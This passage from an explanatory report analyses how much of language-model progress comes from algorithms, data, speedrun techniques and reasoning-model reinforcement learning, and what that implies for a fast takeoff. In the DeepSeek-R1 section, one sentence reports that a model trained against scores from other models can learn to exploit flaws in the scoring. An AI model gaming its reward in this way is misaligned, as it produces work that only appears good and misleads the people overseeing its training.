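The rebalancing in the table changed how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from small experiments that most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. By their rule, ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts, they demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Both took the same compute to train, but Chinchilla trained on four times as much text.

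At small scale the two rules give similar results, which helps explain why the error lasted two years. By the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the error made little difference at the scale of 2017, but it multiplied the compute needed by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and by about 18 at 10^24.

Chinchilla is a clear example of a pure software gain. It required no new chips or new type of network, and other developers could use it as soon as they read the paper. The 3.7× gain was modest, worth about six months of ordinary progress at the illustrative rate of 12.3× a year for effective compute. Finding it took many expensive training runs, and it can't be repeated because it came from correcting an error.

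### Was the transformer a sudden jump?

At 2017 compute levels, the fitted lines imply that the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 77×. This single design change was therefore worth about 21 months of ordinary progress at the same illustrative rate. Other estimates are lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a central estimate of 7.2×, with a range from 3.3× to 45.7×. Hernandez and Brown found that a transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 system to translate from English to French equally well, but that figure includes three years of other improvements.

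Even the lowest of these central estimates is large, and the gain was available on the chips of the time. Published results also show some sign of this gain. When Anson Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of progress in their model to change once, the required compute fell clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before. The difference was much smaller when they set the change in a later year, and they did not consider this strong evidence of a lasting acceleration.

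The rest of the gain came slowly. In the MIT reconstruction, the total gain grew from about 77× in 2017 to 352× in 2023, while the training compute of notable models grew almost 5,000-fold. A developer whose stock of chips stayed fixed from 2017 would have had the 77× gain but not the later increase.

The transformer was also unimpressive at very small scale, where it was only a few times more efficient than an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design could even perform worse than its rivals in small experiments and better only in large ones. Finding another design as important as the transformer may therefore require a lot of compute for testing, even if that design runs on existing chips.

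### Progress relative to what?

When an algorithm's efficiency gain depends on scale, any claim about the yearly rate of software progress depends on which algorithm is the baseline. A developer could switch from LSTMs to transformers and never change its methods again, but use 4.1 times as much compute every year. Its efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6, each year, even though it would be using the same transformer as the year before.

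*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes the same point with mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year as compute grows when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2× when measured against ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, and neither reflects any new idea after the original design.

Part of the 3× a year in the historical estimates came from the growing benefits of the transformer and Chinchilla as developers added chips. In a takeoff on fixed hardware, that part would stop, leaving only new discoveries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore rejects the usual model, in which software multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, however, says the evidence could support either side of the argument about self-improving AI.

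### Weak points in the reconstruction

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were very small. The final ones took three days on eight chips of a type from 2017, and the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, a fiftieth as many as GPT-2. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP, so reaching the 2023 figure of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP means extending the line by five powers of ten. Even the 29× figure seems to depend on some extrapolation, because according to the fitted curve, an LSTM needs well over 10^17 FLOP to reach an adjusted loss of 2.5.

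Small errors in the slopes greatly change the total over such a distance. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the lines still passing through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total could range from 485× to 35,860×. The transformer and Chinchilla account for most of the gain in all these cases, so the conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes dominate is much more reliable than the 3,360× figure.

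The slope for LSTMs is the most doubtful input. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody has made a comparable effort for LSTMs since they fell out of use. Better settings might make LSTMs scale better than they did in these runs. Something similar has already happened with plain gradient descent. Researchers long thought it far inferior to AdamW for training transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with the right settings.

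The total also falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenisation and many small improvements might fill the gap, or the gap might not exist, given how uncertain both numbers are. The transformer's estimated gain also depends on the choice of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. PaLM, one of the largest models in 2022, used almost 200 times as much compute. At that scale the same formula would make the gain five or six times larger, although this requires extrapolating across two more orders of magnitude.

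The team did not test data, left out post-training, and covered only the period up to 2023. Anson Ho, whose estimate they were trying to explain, largely accepts their point about scale dependence. But he doubts that it is the full explanation, because models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and a gain that depends on more compute cannot explain that. Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause, and researchers have since tested that possibility directly on small models.

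### Byrnes's accounting

Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like method to replace language models, estimates that algorithms have contributed even less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that people use "algorithmic progress" for several things that behave differently.

The first is improvement in the learning algorithm itself. Byrnes thinks the transformer made a huge difference, and he counts Chinchilla as correcting a mistake in how developers set up the transformer. Everything else since 2018 probably adds up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. This includes mixture-of-experts designs, the small refinements the MIT team tested and an allowance for tricks it did not examine. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the MIT paper, gives a somewhat higher rate of about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed.

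Engineers also adapt training to particular chips, for example by storing numbers less precisely or moving them around memory more efficiently. Byrnes accepts that this can save a lot of money on a given setup, but the savings are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. Much of this work only offsets new problems. If a company buys more chips and its engineers restore the efficiency lost in connecting them, it has more compute but the same efficiency as before. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, double-counted this kind of work when he guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about 4× a year.

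Better data is another category, which Byrnes thinks matters a great deal for benchmark scores. It includes distillation, which he considers the main reason models have become cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that algorithms reduce the cost of running a model of given quality about 3× a year. The usual estimate for training is also about 3× a year, but Byrnes regards the two as unrelated. He gives no number for two other categories: methods that let models handle long texts, and changes such as reinforcement learning that gave models new abilities.

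Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, an open training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. For $73, it trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes divides this 600-fold fall in cost into 6× from cheaper chips, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so the breakdown shows only that his account is possible. Without the cheaper chips, the fall is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9× a year.

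One reader of Byrnes's post objected that the MIT experiments had not covered more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models, including Muon, a training procedure that the reader credited with a gain of about 2× by itself. Gundlach replied that his team knew of these techniques but had set out to explain an estimate that ends in 2023. Byrnes originally allowed only 3–5× for improvements beyond the transformer and Chinchilla, but raised this to 10× after comments like this one.

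The same reader pointed to Gopher, which reached a given score on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute that two later model families needed. None of the three used distillation or data aimed at the test, so the reader took this as evidence of a large algorithmic gain. Byrnes answered that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books, and that an older model needing less compute than newer ones is hardly a sign of steady algorithmic progress.

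Another reader objected to leaving reinforcement learning out of the efficiency figures. A small model trained this way can match a much larger one that wasn't, which is an efficiency gain by the usual definition. The objection is fair for any total that ignores post-training, including the 3,360× figure. Byrnes disputed only whether the well-known yearly rates included gains from these methods, not their importance.

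A third objection was to his claim that the 8-month halving time results mostly from scale dependence. The dataset contains many models from after 2018 with different dates and amounts of compute. If methods had not improved, later models should have done no better than earlier ones with the same compute, and the fit should have shown this. The reader conceded that the results are very noisy because date and compute rise together so closely in the data.

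The size of these gains matters to Byrnes because of an older disagreement over takeoff. A new method will become powerful slowly if people need thousands of person-years to find the improvements that make it efficient, but the jump could be abrupt if they get close to its limit soon after discovering it. Byrnes reads the history of language models as support for the second possibility, since he sees one large change, one correction to it, and otherwise less than a 10× gain in about seven years. A reader drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers, expecting software gains to run out early and takeoff to wait for more chips. The two conclusions are compatible if progress within a method is slow and jumps come from discovering new methods. Byrnes does not consider the analogy strong evidence either way.

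## Two tests on small models: better data and the NanoGPT speedrun

In 2026 Dwarkesh Patel's interview show, the Dwarkesh Podcast, published an experiment that tested Ho's suspicion about data by varying the data and the model separately. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors keep the training text fixed and change almost everything else. Both tests are tiny; the largest runs in the data experiment used 10^19 FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of a leading training run in 2026.

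### Old data with new models, new data with old ones

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel's team chose a published model recipe (the network's design and training settings) and a public dataset of training text. The recipes start with OpenAI's GPT-2 and end with OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and filters them much more elaborately, for example with classifiers that predict which pages will improve a model.

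The team then trained models using old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and training tokens.

They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They did not use loss, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. A reader objected that perplexity is the usual way to compare pretrained models, but any choice of test text would have favoured some datasets over others.

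To calculate an efficiency gain, the team plotted the score against training compute for each combination. They took the old version's score at a given budget and looked for the smallest budget at which the new version matched it.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data between 2019 and 2025 gave a 12× gain, and changes to the model gave 3.7×. Multiplying the two gives 44×, but the measured gain from changing both was 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years. On these figures, someone who already had the 2025 data gained only about 25% more from the model changes.

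This seems at odds with the team's conclusion that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They trained every recipe on every dataset at one compute budget. Adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. But gains that add up in test scores don't necessarily multiply in compute, because an extra point can take more compute at some scores than at others. The team also trained each combination only once, so some of the pattern is noise. The 15× figure is the safer estimate of how much compute a developer would have saved by changing both the recipe and the data.

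The 15× gain took six years, but it equals only about 13 months of ordinary progress at the illustrative rate of 12.3× a year. The average yearly gain over those six years was about half the usual estimate of 3×. The team gives several reasons, including gains that appear only at larger scale and improvements it did not test, such as better ways of splitting text into tokens.

### How far the 12× can be trusted

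The choice of test affects the result for data more than the result for models. Training on the Pile, a 2020 dataset, gave much worse results than training on OpenWebText, even though the Pile is larger and more varied. The Pile contains medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions about everyday English. The ranking might have been different on a programming test.

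*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives another estimate of the effect of better data, based on Andrej Karpathy's retraining of GPT-2. Karpathy used a newer, filtered dataset and matched the original model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The smallest version needed about a tenth as many tokens as OpenAI had probably used, and the largest needed between a quarter and a third. Much of the saving may come from avoiding OpenAI's mistakes, since OpenAI seems to have trained on the same text many times. The paper's guess is that better text alone accounts for only a 2–4× saving.

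The smaller saving for the larger model is consistent with a warning from Patel's team that careful filtering may matter less at the frontier. A small model can retain only a little of what it reads, so learning from poor text leaves less capacity for good text. A large model can absorb far more, and strict filtering would leave so little text that training would have to repeat it dozens of times. Leading developers need even more text because they train models on up to 100 times as much as the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size, an approach they use because smaller models are cheaper to run.

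The 3.7× for model changes probably understates their value. Much of the research since 2019 went into keeping large training runs from breaking down, for example by preventing the numbers inside the network from growing out of control. This work lets developers use more chips and more text. Few of these failures occur in runs as small as 10^19 FLOP, so the experiment measures almost none of the benefit of preventing them.

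Better data could still contribute to a sudden jump, since it needs no new chips. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to the team that AI researchers could find better data largely by trial and error, training small models on different selections and comparing the results. Automation might therefore greatly speed up this kind of progress. However, most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and selecting from a fixed archive can improve the data only so far.

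### Training on the output of a stronger model

Developers can also have a model write new training text, known as synthetic data. The leading companies use a lot of it, but Patel's team did not test how well it works. They consider this question crucial, because pretraining progress would stall if better filtering stopped producing gains and nothing replaced it.

Distillation uses a stronger model's output more directly. Ordinary text shows the model being trained, the student, only that "chocolate" came after "I really like". A stronger model, the teacher, can supply its probabilities for every possible next word, perhaps 5% for "chocolate", 4% for "coffee" and almost nothing for "gravel". The student learns more from each position, so it needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can instead train the student on text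 the teacher writes, which is a use of synthetic data.

The reduction in compute is much smaller if the teacher's training is counted. Suppose training the teacher took 10^26 FLOP, and the student then needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a level that would have taken 10^25 FLOP with ordinary text. The student's efficiency gain is 10×, but the two training runs together took 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, about ten times what training the student on ordinary text would have taken.

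Generating the text takes compute too. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it generates, while training takes about six. If a teacher with a trillion parameters generates ten trillion tokens, it uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the compute needed to train a 100-billion-parameter student on them. A developer whose largest runs use 10^27 FLOP can spare that much compute, but most others can't.

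These methods help the leading developer far less than those behind it, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The main exception is work that a computer can check. There, a developer can train on only the model's correct solutions, which are better than what the model usually writes, without needing a stronger model.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In May 2024, Karpathy's code could train a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. Jordan (2024) turned this into a race, *Modded-NanoGPT*, to reach a loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27) on a fixed sample of web text. Entrants may redesign the network and the training procedure but may not change the stream of training text, and they must repeat the run enough times to show that the result was not luck.

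The record time fell below three minutes by January 2025. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it stayed near three minutes until July, when competitors found more improvements. By March 2026 it was 86 seconds. Progress had slowed from a 15× speed-up in the first eight months to about 2.1× in the next 14. Then a single entry that combined half a dozen changes cut the time from 68 to 40 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut it to 6.7 seconds in October 2026, about 400 times faster than the original.

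| Date | Main change | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Better step sizes and encoding of word order | 45 to 31.4 minutes | 1.4× |
| October 2024 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes | 1.3× |
| October 2024 | Newer network components | 22.3 to 15.2 minutes | 1.5× |
| November 2024 | Extra connections between layers | 10.8 to 8.2 minutes | 1.3× |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a faster way to process long texts | 7.2 to 5.0 minutes | 1.4× |
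| 2026 | Combined entry | 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | 1.7× |
| October 2026 | Hints from a lookup table | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 6.0× |

The rapid start is weak evidence of how fast researchers can discover new methods. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken straight from existing papers or software contributed a factor of 6.7 to the 31× speed-up to March 2026, and adapted techniques contributed a further factor of 3.0. Ideas invented during the speedrun contributed a factor of only 1.6. Competitors were mostly updating an old design with existing improvements, which is faster than inventing them.

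Once they had caught up, progress became slow and fairly regular. METR (2026) later interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At that rate, halving the time would take 69 improvements, or about 1,100 hours. Brunborg's one idea equalled about 178 such improvements, which would have taken more than 2,800 hours at the same rate.

### Muon and the lookup table

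AdamW, the usual optimizer, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix, a rectangular grid of numbers, and adjusts the whole grid together. The proposed change G can be written as

G = U S V^T

where U and V contain a set of independent directions, and S contains the strength of the change in each. Muon replaces G with approximately U V^T. This makes all the strengths about equal, so a few strong directions no longer dominate the update. Calculating U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon gets close with five rounds of matrix multiplication. Jordan reports that it learns from the same text about 1.5 times as efficiently as the older method and adds less than 2% to the running time.

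The first record set with Muon was 1.26× faster than the previous record. Competitors later improved the method and spread its extra computation across the eight chips, which brought the total speedup from Muon to about 1.6×. The method came from earlier speedruns on small images, and developers have since used it to train large language models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Brunborg took a very different approach. He used the machine's ordinary processors (CPUs), which had been mostly idle while the H100s did the training, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists short token sequences and the tokens that most often came next. The model receives these likely next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

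Some passages in the test text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, appear only a handful of times in those 37 billion tokens. A model without hints has a loss of 3.4–4.6 on these passages, compared with 0.03–0.19 for the record-holder, which can almost reproduce them verbatim. But most of the gain comes from ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertising copy.

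### Better learning or busier chips?

A developer can shorten training by using fewer operations or by getting the chips to do more operations per second. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI systems to estimate how many operations each record up to early 2026 required. Better use of the chips made training only about 1.1× faster, and nearly all the rest of the speedup came from needing fewer operations.

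Jordan's figures support this. By early 2025, training time had fallen 15-fold, while the number of training tokens had fallen nearly 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. If each token took about as much computation as before, everything else sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1.

The figure is low partly because Karpathy's starting code already used the chips well. The study estimates that better use of hardware roughly halved the cost of training GPT-2 between 2019 and 2024, but the data are so poor that the true effect could be close to zero. The 1.1× is also probably out of date. Several 2026 records store more of the numbers in eight bits, which lets the chips process them faster, and Brunborg's entry uses processors that had been idle. Even the time spent loading data matters in a seven-second run.

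### What AI agents have added

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* showed in 2025 that AI agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun records, even with hints. By March 2026, four official records credited an AI agent alongside a person. Each cut the time by 0.5% to 1.3%, which was typical of human entries at that stage. One agent discovered that the training code had been ignoring a setting for months.

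METR also ran agents by themselves, starting from the March 2026 record. It looked for the break-even budget, above which a person would achieve more than the agent for the same money. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did, but the highest break-even budget was about $3,000, which corresponds to a gain of little more than 1%. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, although METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less.

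Agents have done better in a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that completed about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 hours of H200 chip time. One needed 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning and combining published methods, but when the company required new ideas, none of theirs improved on the starting point. In a later comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, but the human record had by then fallen to 2,600.

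### From 124 million parameters to the frontier

Some of the speedrun's gains carry over to larger models. Jordan applied the October 2024 version to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times as many as the speedrun's model, and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233 instead of Karpathy's $576. This cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, whereas on the small model the same version was about 3.5 times faster than the original.

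Jordan expects some techniques to fail at larger scale, particularly those that restrict what the network can do, such as a cap on how strongly it can favour one token. Competitors also tune dozens of settings for one size of model, and the best values may differ for another size. They can miss good ideas too, because they would discard a method that helps only at larger scale.

Brunborg's record is the closest thing in either test to a sudden jump. One person made training six times faster on the same machine. If a leading developer could get the same gain, it would equal eight or nine months of ordinary progress.

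There are good reasons to doubt that it could. A model this small, trained for seconds, trains on only a small fraction of the available text, and the table gives it access to far more. The 37 billion tokens are about 50 times as many as the early-2025 record run trained on. Leading developers already train on trillions of tokens, and their models are large enough to memorize many common phrases and famous passages. Looking up a quotation also lowers the loss without improving the model's reasoning or programming. The table might still help a large model with rare facts, but a model that had already trained on the same text would gain much less from looking it up.

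## Reasoning models: a new training method on top of old base models

In 2024 OpenAI introduced frontier models that reasoned far better than earlier ones, although their pretraining loss had hardly changed. It released o1-preview in September, the full o1 in December and o3 in April 2025. These reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI keeps the details secret, but the best guess in AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that OpenAI took existing base models (models that have finished pretraining) and trained them further, using high-quality examples and reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can grade.

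### How the training works

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3, and trained a first version, R1-Zero, on mathematics, programming and logic problems. DeepSeek showed the model no worked solutions at this stage. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, with its reasoning first and the final answer last.
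2. A program checked the answers, for example by comparing a number with the correct one or by running code against tests. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did answers in the right format.
3. For each answer, the training procedure calculated an advantage, A = (r − m)/s, where r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 answers and s is their standard deviation.
4. The procedure adjusted the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how far each step could push the model.

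If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and we count only the reward for correctness, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always, and a base model good enough to solve some of them at the start.

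Before this training, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. Training raised this to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the model answered each problem 16 times and the most common answer counted. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait". Nobody had programmed these habits. Answers that contained them were presumably correct more often, so the training made them more common.

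Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the finished R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next it had the model write many answers, kept the best ones and trained on them together with other material, about 800,000 examples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A last round of reinforcement learning also covered ordinary requests, using other models to score the answers. DeepSeek used these scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, which is much harder to do when a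 program checks a mathematical answer.

### How large was the gain?

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses, which let outsiders separate the effect of this training from that of better base models. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability, which is similar to the ECI. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. The losses and Anthropic scores in the table below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, and the public ECI scores come from Epoch AI.

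| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored about ten points lower on both indexes. OpenAI took 11 months to gain the 18 ECI points between GPT-4o and o3. Non-reasoning models were gaining about 6 points a year, so at that pace the same rise would have taken about three years.

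Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the gain in terms of compute instead. The study fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's models to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate was about 9× on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and with Anthropic's Claude models included, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×.

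A 10× gain equals 11 months of progress at the illustrative rate of 12.3× a year, but o1's 14-point lead over GPT-4o equals more than two years at the ECI's old pace. Either effective compute at the frontier was growing more slowly than 12.3× a year, or the 10× estimate is too low. Epoch AI warns that its method may underestimate the gain because it doesn't account for other training improvements among the older models used to draw the curve.

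The gain was also uneven. Reasoning models did better on about 90% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, but improved little at writing fiction or guessing where a photo was taken. Benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, so the 90% figure probably overstates how broadly the method helps in ordinary work.

### The change of trend

A new method could bring one jump and then leave progress at its old pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: METR's time horizon, WeirdML V2, the ECI and an index of mathematics tests. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. WeirdML V2 tests how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

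For each measure, the researchers tested eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted the curves to early models only, checked the predictions for the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the test. This procedure penalises flexible curves that fit past data well but predict badly.

On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models made the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the slopes at 14 and 6 ECI points a year. When o1-preview came out, the two lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. The steeper slope soon mattered much more than this initial jump. By June 2026 the best model scored 162.5, about 30 points above the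 old line's level in September 2024. At the old pace, that gain would have taken nearly five years instead of 21 months.

It is uncertain whether reasoning models caused the acceleration. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, although it also had only a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Some steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the data can't rule out a gradual speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the acceleration in METR's time horizon to October. But leading models are released too rarely to date such a change to the month.

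The September update also counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so its steeper line includes gains from whatever else developers have improved since then, such as data and base models. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is better evidence that reinforcement learning caused a large gain, because the loss barely changed. However, that comparison covers less than a year.

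### How much hardware did it take?

The first reasoning models needed little extra training compute. Epoch AI thinks the additional training most likely used less than 20% of the compute used to train the base model. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports Ege Erdil's estimate that this training took 6 × 10^23 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and cost about a million dollars. That is 20% of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pretrain its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The estimate assumes that the model generated about two trillion tokens during reinforcement learning.

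DeepSeek's published settings imply a lower figure. In 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would be only 0.2 trillion tokens, a tenth of Erdil's number. On the same assumptions about compute per token, R1-Zero's training took at most about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of pretraining. The later stages of R1 added to this, but applying the main discovery took very little compute.

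OpenAI then scaled up this training method quickly, releasing o3 four months after o1. *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes o3 as using ten times as much training compute as o1, which Epoch AI takes to mean compute for reinforcement learning alone.

Reasoning models also use more compute per answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended reasoning switched off. Switching it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI compared the two modes and attributed roughly half of the total gain to the training and half to the longer answers.

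For a takeoff on fixed hardware, the extra compute needed to run reasoning models is a bigger problem than the extra compute needed to train them. Training happens once, but a model that writes 20 times as many tokens per task uses about 20 times as much chip time on every task, so the same chips can do only about a twentieth as many tasks at once. A developer that wants to run millions of AI researchers would therefore have to accept fewer of them in exchange for part of the gain in ability.

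More training can recover some of this. The philosopher Toby Ord found that the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 improved results about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. The step from o3 to GPT-5 fits this pattern if OpenAI again used ten times as much reinforcement learning. Each further tenfold increase would therefore let a model reach the same result with about a third of the tokens. Such an increase is worthwhile while reinforcement learning is a small part of the training budget, but not once it takes up most of it.

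### The slowdown that Epoch AI predicted

Labs could scale up reinforcement learning rapidly because it initially used so little compute. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09× |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8× |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5× |

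The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning barely raises the total budget, and the second less than doubles it. The third requires more than five times as many chips or as much time. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Dario Amodei made a similar point in January 2025, when he said the field was at a "crossover point" where a new method could make big gains quickly because companies had spent so little on it.

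In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that if the compute used for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with that of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. Its growth would then fall to about 4× a year, and progress might slow as well. Suitable problems could also run out, or the experiments needed to choose them could become too expensive. But Epoch AI did not rule out that better data and algorithms had caused most of the progress, in which case it could continue without such fast growth in compute.

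No slowdown had appeared by mid-2026. The best ECI score rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and at the same rate from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model released in the next two months beat that score, though gaps of this length are common. By the end of November, Ivanov was citing an Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year for the whole frontier, faster than the September figure.

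This is a weaker refutation than it looks. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which had been falling slowly for years, began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. That was just when the gains from reinforcement learning were supposed to fade, so they may have faded as predicted while better pretraining made up the difference. Companies do not publish how they divide their training compute between the two, so the ECI alone cannot show whether this happened.

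The budget limit may also not yet have constrained training. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including models that advanced the frontier (reported by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about five times that amount. If McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, Anthropic could have used much more compute for it before its runs were as large as those other developers had already done.

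### Progress at a fixed pretraining loss

Ivanov's study of open models gives the most direct estimate of how much progress comes from outside pretraining. It fits scores as a linear function of the base model's loss and the release date, and estimates that scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 ECI points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models overall were improving by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

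The fit explains 90% of the variation in scores, and the result changes little when the test text is code, web pages or a mixture. Larger changes to the analysis, such as using models from only one developer, can shift the estimate more, though 52% stays within the error bars of every version Ivanov tried. The sample is small, with 19 models over 18 months.

The 52% may not apply to closed models, partly because developers of open models often train on the output of stronger ones. For example, Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning partly on answers from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1 in the same way. Some of the 6.9 points a year may therefore come from copying stronger models, which the leading developer cannot do. But leading companies have more compute for reinforcement learning and probably better training problems. They might also shift more effort into post-training if an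 agreement capped their pretraining loss.

OpenAI's history suggests a higher share, at least for a time. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. Their ECI scores were 126.2 and 153.3, a rise of about 10 points a year, almost all from post-training and longer answers. That period includes the first, cheapest years of reinforcement learning, so it may be a poor guide to what a company could do next without changing its base model.

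Models with the same loss can also use different amounts of compute. The later models in both comparisons generally had more reinforcement learning and wrote longer answers, so neither figure shows how fast ability would rise if a developer had to keep its total compute constant.

### How quickly DeepSeek caught up

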